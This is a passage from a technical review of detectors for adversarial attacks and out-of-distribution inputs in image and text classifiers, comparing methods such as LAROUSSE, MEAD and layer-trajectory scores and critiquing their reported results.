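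Colombo and colleagues conclude that semantic attacks, which change whole words, are harder to detect than character attacks, but their results for individual attacks suggest the opposite. LAROUSSE's mean FPR is 50 for the three character attacks and 31 for the six word attacks, and the AUROCs also show that word attacks were easier to detect. IGA, the word attack LAROUSSE detected worst, probably looks harder than it is, because it failed to fool the IMDB classifiers and its average therefore leaves out the easiest dataset.

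GPT-2 perplexity had fewer false alarms than LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug with both encoders and on IGA with BERT, although LAROUSSE had the higher AUROC in each case. The two scores probably respond to different things. A language model assigns a low probability to a misspelt word but not to a fluent substitute, which would explain why GPT-2 did so badly on BAE and the adjusted TextFooler. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining different kinds of score, and these results support that.

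Small differences between detectors should carry little weight here. Choosing a different random set of clean texts changed the FPR on IMDB by more than 30 points for two of the attacks, which is ten times LAROUSSE's lead over the better Mahalanobis variant on RoBERTa.

### Does a missing gradient protect the detector?

Both papers present HM depth as a security advantage as well as a better score. Many attacks use gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would change the output. HM depth, as computed in practice, has no useful gradient because the score stays constant until the embedding crosses one of the stored cuts, then jumps. Mahalanobis distance and GPT-2 perplexity, however, are differentiable.

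The argument is true of one tool, but it doesn't cover the attacker's overall chances. Some attackers only need to query a system and observe its answers. The jumps are also an artefact of the approximation. With 10,000 cuts, each jump is tiny, and exact HM depth varies smoothly if the data distribution is smooth.

Testing the claim would require attackers who know about the detector and try to fool both it and the classifier. Colombo and colleagues leave this to future work, calling an attack on LAROUSSE a challenging research question. Picot and colleagues make the same claim in HAMPER's abstract, and the results they report there do not include such a test either.

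LAROUSSE's non-differentiability is a reason to expect gradient-based attacks to be harder, but this protection still needs to be tested. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which the LAROUSSE paper cites, that defences relying on missing or misleading gradients could fail once attackers took the defence into account. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023), which Piantanida co-authored, also concedes that no defence seems completely invulnerable to attackers who know that much about it.

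### MEAD, a stricter test

Even attackers who know nothing about the detector can evade it much more often than a single-attack evaluation suggests. In *MEAD*, Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), including Piantanida, proposed a stricter evaluation. They attack each image in several ways and discard the versions that fail to fool the classifier. The detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every remaining version. They count false alarms on clean images as usual.

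The rule is demanding. If a detector caught each of twelve attacks 95% of the time, and its misses were independent, it would catch all twelve on only 54% of images. The rule also lowers the AUROC expected from random guessing. With $k$ attacks and independent random scores, it is $1/(k+1)$, or 20% for four attacks, rather than 50%. A MEAD score in the fifties is therefore poor, but not necessarily equivalent to random guessing.

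Granese and colleagues varied both the att
algorithm and its objective, the quantity an attack tries to maximise. They explain why with a small example of two overlapping clouds of points. One objective pushed points deep into the opposite class, while another left them near the boundary, where the classifier is least certain. A simple detector trained on the first kind of point had an accuracy of 71%, which fell to 62% on the second. When the detector was trained on the second kind, accuracy fell from 87% to 63% on the first. The example also shows a problem for depth, since a centrality score would accept points deep inside the wrong class.

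On CIFAR10, something similar happened to feature squeezing, which compares the classifier's predictions on an image and on a simplified copy. In one family of attacks its AUROC was 92.8 with the usual objective and 73.5 with another. Under MEAD it was 75.4. (That can be higher than 73.5 because the two tests discard different failed attacks.)

They tested five detectors, none of them based on depth. The three supervised ones were trained on PGD with a limit of 0.03125, as in HAMPER's sample run. NSS, which looks for disturbances in the statistical regularities of natural images, did best on CIFAR10, with an average AUROC of 71.8 and an average FPR of 66.1. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, the best AUROC was 93.4. The supervised detectors gained little overall from having seen attacks. The same comparison would be useful for HAMPER, whose blind setting only partly addresses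 the problem, because a detector can generalise well to each new attack separately and still miss one version of most images.

As Granese and colleagues acknowledge, MEAD is also limited because its attackers do not know which detector they face. MEAD is stricter than STAKEOUT, which scores each attack separately, but it does not test the claim about gradients.

The minimax paper is a response to MEAD. Its method combines four small detectors, each trained on attacks with a different objective, and reweights them for each input. On CIFAR10 the combination beat NSS in most settings. In the most extreme case, with 13 simultaneous attacks, its AUROC was 88.9 against 9.4 for NSS, although NSS remained ahead on several of the attacks most similar to its own training data. Adding NSS as a fifth detector helped in those cases. Any detector that outputs a probability can be added, so HAMPER might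 be more useful as part of such a combination than as a replacement for it. *Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) later addressed the harder case where the defender has no data to train a defence.

### Newer detectors

Recent work often looks for inconsistency between layers instead of distance from a class. *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* describes a small regression model that predicts the features of deeper layers from those of early ones, and treats a large prediction error as a sign of attack. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) combines two measures of inconsistency so that an attack that evades one may still trigger the other. Its detector calibrates on clean data only, so any comparison with HAMPER would have to account for the fact that HAMPER learns from attacked images. LAROUSSE would be the more natural depth-based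 method to compare it with.

*Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) describes unsupervised methods as often simpler and better at generalising across attacks. The MEAD results support a weaker version of this claim, since the supervised and unsupervised detectors performed about equally.

Researchers have also moved towards testing defences against attackers who know about them. Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) train their detector, RADAR, on examples optimised to fool both the classifier and the detector. Jatho and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Open-Set Approaches to Adversarial Defense*, studied classifiers with an extra "none of the above" class for unusual inputs. Existing attacks failed against these classifiers in identifiable ways. After adapting the attacks, Jatho and colleagues found that the extra class alone did not solve the problem. LAROUSSE's published results all come from attacks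 that had not been adapted to it.

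## Following an input through the layers: trajectories and combined scores

TRUSTED averages a text's embeddings across layers and then scores the average. In two other papers, one on images and one on text, Piantanida and his co-authors instead scored each layer separately and then combined the scores.

*A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues, 2023) borrows from functional data analysis, the branch of statistics in which each observation is a whole curve, such as the temperature over one day. A day can be unusual as a curve even if no single reading is, for instance if it is warm at night and cool at noon. The paper treats a network's layers like the hours of the day. Each image gives one number per layer, and these numbers form a curve, or "trajectory". An out-of-distribution (OOD) image should have an unusual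 trajectory.

### From embeddings to a curve

The method first averages the training embeddings of each class $y$ at each layer $\ell$, which gives a class mean $\mu_{\ell,y}$. For a new image with embedding $z_\ell$ and predicted class probabilities $\sigma_y(x)$, the layer's number is

$$d_\ell(x)=\sum_{y}\sigma_y(x)\,\|z_\ell\|\cos\angle(z_\ell,\mu_{\ell,y})$$

Each term is the length of the embedding's projection onto a class mean, weighted by the probability the network assigns to that class. The number is large when the embedding is long and points the same way as the means of the likely classes. The logits count as one more layer, so a network with $L$ layers gives $L+1$ numbers.

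Dividing each number by the largest training value at that layer puts the layers on a common scale. Call the rescaled curve $\bar\phi(x)$ and the average of the rescaled training curves $\bar u$. The score is their inner product:

$$s(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{L+1}\bar\phi_j(x)\,\bar u_j$$

A low score marks the image as OOD. Nothing in the procedure requires OOD examples or a covariance matrix.

This detector's score is not a depth, because it keeps rising as the curve gets higher, whereas a depth falls in every direction away from the centre. Dadalto and colleagues use halfspace depth only to check that the class means are central, and they found that a class's mean was deeper than any of its training embeddings. This check is easy to pass in high dimensions, where individual embeddings tend to lie far from the centre while an average of many lies close to it.

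### Does the order of the layers matter?

The paper's motivation is that an input passes through the layers in sequence and leaves a correlated trace. However, the score is a weighted sum, so reordering the layers reorders the entries of $\bar\phi$ and $\bar u$ in the same way and leaves the total unchanged.

Suppose the average training curve over three layers is 0.4, 0.5, 0.6. An image with exactly this curve and an image with the falling curve 0.6, 0.5, 0.47 both score 0.77. An image at 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 scores 1.54 and counts as the most normal of the three, even though its last value is higher than any training image's. The detector therefore misses curves with ordinary values but the wrong shape, which is the kind of anomaly that functional data analysis is good at finding.

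Dadalto and colleagues say themselves that the method is equivalent to a linear model on the layer scores, which is a special case of the functional linear model. They add that for piecewise linear curves the ordinary inner product is equivalent to the one for functions, the integral of the product of the two curves. The two are not equal, though. Between neighbouring layers with values $a_0,a_1$ on one curve and $b_0,b_1$ on the other, the integral is

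$$\tfrac13(a_0b_0+a_1b_1)+\tfrac16(a_0b_1+a_1b_0)$$

The second bracket links each layer to its neighbour, so the true functional version would depend slightly on the order of the layers. It would still treat high curves as normal. The authors suspect that richer function spaces could improve the method, which they call a baseline.

The curves are also short, with six points for ResNet-50 and fifteen for the vision transformer. Taking the output of every convolution inside the blocks gave longer curves, but they were so noisy that the authors suggested smoothing them.

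*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) introduces BLOOD, a detector for text classifiers that does depend on the order of the layers. It measures how sharply one layer's embedding responds to small changes in the previous layer's, using the sum of squared partial derivatives, $\|J_\ell\|_F^2$. Training should smooth these transitions more for normal texts than for out-of-distribution ones. Computing every derivative would take too long, so BLOOD averages $(w^\top J_\ell v)^2$ over random vectors $v$ and $w$, which gives the same value in expectation.

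Following the whole sequence did not help much here either. The last transition alone beat the average over all transitions in 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, and Mahalanobis distance beat both versions of BLOOD in 15. But BLOOD needs only the model's weights, whereas Mahalanobis distance also needs training data.

### Results on images

Dadalto and colleagues tested five networks trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of everyday objects and animals. They took OOD images from iNaturalist (species), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures. They set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of normal images, and they reported the share of OOD images it caught. The table gives averages in percent and compares the method with whichever rival had the highest AUROC.

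| Network | Trajectory projection: AUROC / OOD caught | Strongest rival: AUROC / OOD caught |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 / 74.5 | ReAct: 93.0 / 67.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.2 / 69.2 | ReAct: 89.4 / 53.2 |
| BiT-S-101 | 90.0 / 63.1 | IGEOOD: 85.3 / 47.9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 87.8 / 50.3 | KL matching: 82.2 / 29.7 |
| ViT-B-16 | 86.8 / 44.7 | Mahalanobis: 88.2 / 52.1 |

(ReAct caps unusually large activations before scoring. IGEOOD is an earlier detector that Piantanida co-wrote, and KL matching compares the predicted probabilities with typical ones for each class.)

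The projection had the best results on all four convolutional networks but not on ViT-B-16, the vision transformer. Using Mahalanobis distances as the layer scores raised its ViT-B-16 result to 88.8 / 56.1, slightly better than using the Mahalanobis distance on the penultimate layer alone.

Most of the projection's advantage over ReAct, its strongest rival on ResNet-50, comes from the Textures dataset, where the projection caught 83.2% of the images and ReAct caught 48.7%. On the other three datasets, ReAct caught more on average, 74.2% against 71.6%. The pattern is the same on the vision transformer, where combining Mahalanobis scores over layers raised the share of images caught from 46.3% to 79.1% on Textures but lowered it on each of the other three datasets. So the earlier layers seem to help with texture in particular, and averaging over the four datasets makes the benefit look more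 general than it is.

On DenseNet-121 the authors also gave the same curves to standard anomaly detectors.

| Method on DenseNet-121 | AUROC | OOD caught |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer's number alone | 90.5 | 65.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance on the curves | 80.1 | 40.3 |
| Isolation forest on the curves | 85.6 | 56.1 |
| One-class support vector machine on the curves | 87.0 | 60.8 |
| Trajectory projection | 92.4 | 68.6 |

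(The paper gives slightly different averages for this detector in its two tables. The difference is much larger on iNaturalist, where it caught 65.7% in one and 80.4% in the other.)

The standard methods may fail because they flag curves that are unusually high as well as unusually low, while the projection flags only low ones. OOD images mostly had lower scores in these experiments, so a one-sided detector would miss little by ignoring high curves and would avoid false alarms from them. One-sided versions of the other methods would test this. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the standard methods fail because of the sequential dependence between layers. That is hard to accept because their own score also ignores the order of the layers, and Mahalanobis distance, which explicitly models the correlations between layers, did worst of all.

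### Combining layer scores on text

*Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, by Darrin, Staerman, Piantanida and others, is more general. It can use any anomaly score, which it computes at every layer for every class, giving a table of $L\times C$ numbers for each text. It then combines the layers' scores into one score per class and takes the lowest, since only an OOD text should look odd in every class.

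The team tried three layer scores: Mahalanobis distance, IRW depth, and a cosine score based on the most similar training text. The cosine score compares a text with the whole training set rather than with each class, so it needs no final minimum. One way to combine the layer scores is to take their mean or median. Another is to use an anomaly detector to measure how unusual the new text's set of scores is compared with those of the training texts. The team used isolation forest, which measures how few random splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, and local outlier factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours. They also used the three layer scores as combiners, so IRW depth appears in both roles.

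TRUSTED lost its lead on their benchmark, MILTOOD-C. The benchmark pairs each training dataset with OOD datasets in the same language (English, French, German or Spanish), because every method easily detected a change of language. The paper gives the total as 186 pairs in one place and 180 in another. It also gives the maximum number of classes as 150, but the training dataset with the most classes in the appendix's list of pairs, a set of banking queries, has 77.

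The table shows average AUROCs. The last column is an oracle, which uses the OOD labels to pick the best single layer for each test.

| Layer score | Last layer | Mean | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | IRW as combiner | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cosine | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| IRW | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

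The team found that the last layer was rarely the best one, and that the best one changed with the OOD dataset. Picking the best layer would gain 24 points for IRW but only 3 for Mahalanobis. Isolation forest came within a point of that oracle for both scores, without seeing any OOD text.

IRW is the weakest of the three layer scores. Its best combination reached only 0.89, less than Mahalanobis achieved on the last layer alone. As a combiner, IRW did poorly with Mahalanobis and IRW scores but produced the best result in the table, 0.99, with cosine scores. Its task there is much easier than scoring embeddings, because the cloud has about a dozen dimensions instead of 768 and includes every training text. For Mahalanobis and IRW scores, the team built a separate cloud for each class, which leaves fewer points in each and may partly explain the worse results.

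The 0.99 needs replication before anyone relies on it. The printed formulas compute the reference scores by comparing each training text with a training set that includes it. Each text's closest match is then itself, so its cosine score is −1 at every layer and all the reference points are identical. Every new text would have an IRW depth of zero. The code must have done something else, but the paper does not explain what. On the French datasets, using cosine in both roles gave an average AUROC of 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.00. Such perfect results are a reason to check whether any test texts were also in the reference set.

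The sign convention is also confusing, because a high score in this paper means OOD, the opposite of TRUSTED and the trajectory projection. The IRW formula lacks the minus sign it needs, both as a layer score and as a combiner. The appendix defines the AUROC as the probability that a normal text has the higher anomaly score, which would give a good detector a value near zero. A simple sign reversal in the code would have been obvious from the results, at least with cosine scores.

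Combining Mahalanobis scores across layers takes a lot of memory. With one covariance matrix per layer and class, a twelve-layer encoder with 77 classes needs 924 matrices. If each matrix is 768 by 768, together they hold about 545 million numbers, roughly five times the number of parameters in BERT-base.

### Is the final layer the wrong one?

The evidence against using the last layer is weaker for images. Darrin's team ran the same kind of experiment on a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR and found that the last layer was usually the best, which they listed among their negative results. This finding is consistent with the small gain that Dadalto and colleagues got on ViT-B-16.

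Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, compared seven families of vision model. The best single layer was usually the final one or close to it. Averaging the scores of three to six well-chosen layers helped CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions, but barely changed vision transformers trained on labelled images. They found that the layers of the label-trained models were more alike, so each extra layer added less.

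With one version of CLIP and ImageNet as the normal data, averaging reduced the share of OOD images wrongly accepted as normal from 42.3% to 30.7%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. This share fell most on Textures, from 57.3% to 25.5%, but rose on SUN, from 37.4% to 45.6%. With a larger version of CLIP, the overall share fell by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Results on medical images also suggest that the best layer depends on what has changed. Rai, Di Salvo and colleagues (2026) tested UniMedCLIP, a CLIP-style medical model, in *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation*. Early layers were best for tissue slides, where texture matters most, and middle layers were best for brain scans. Guglielmo and Masana (2025) similarly warn in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* that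 how useful intermediate layers are may depend on the type of shift.

Whoever deploys a detector has to choose its layers without knowing the shift in advance. Meza De la Jara and colleagues pick the combination whose scores on normal images are most concentrated, as measured by the entropy of a histogram. Rai and colleagues found that changing the number of bars in the histogram could lower AUROC by up to 19.3 points, so they average over several histograms. On brain scans, their version raised UniMedCLIP's AUROC from 55.2 to 100 for the OOD images most similar to the normal ones. On tissue slides it reached only 54.6, close to guessing, and with a second model, BioMedCLIP, it reached 36.4, compared with 52.7 for the final layer alone.

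The criterion itself may be flawed. In *CLASP*, Islam, Bhandary Panambur and colleagues (2026) found only a weak relationship between low entropy and good detection on the tissue slides. The best number of layers also varied, since using more layers helped on the slides and using fewer helped on chest X-rays.

Another option is to choose layers separately for each image. In *Not All Layers Are Equal*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and Ranasinghe (2026) trained a small network to do this for CLIP. On ImageNet, their detector missed 18.9% of OOD images, compared with 30.7% for the fixed combination from *Mysteries of the Deep*. Choosing layers per image may not explain the whole gap, since the new detector's scores also use local patches of the image. It was also trained on web images standing in for OOD data, which the methods of Dadalto's and Darrin's teams do not use. When crops of normal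 images replaced the web images in training, it missed 26.7%.

Islam and colleagues also question reducing each layer to a single number. Two images can have the same highest similarity at every layer and still differ considerably in how closely they match each written description. Their detector keeps all the similarities from the selected layers, adds a compressed version of the image embeddings, and computes a Mahalanobis distance on the result. It reached an AUROC of 87.5 on the tissue slides with UniMedCLIP, but with BioMedCLIP a Mahalanobis distance on the image embeddings alone did better. The same objection applies to the trajectory projection, which keeps only an embedding's projection onto the class means.
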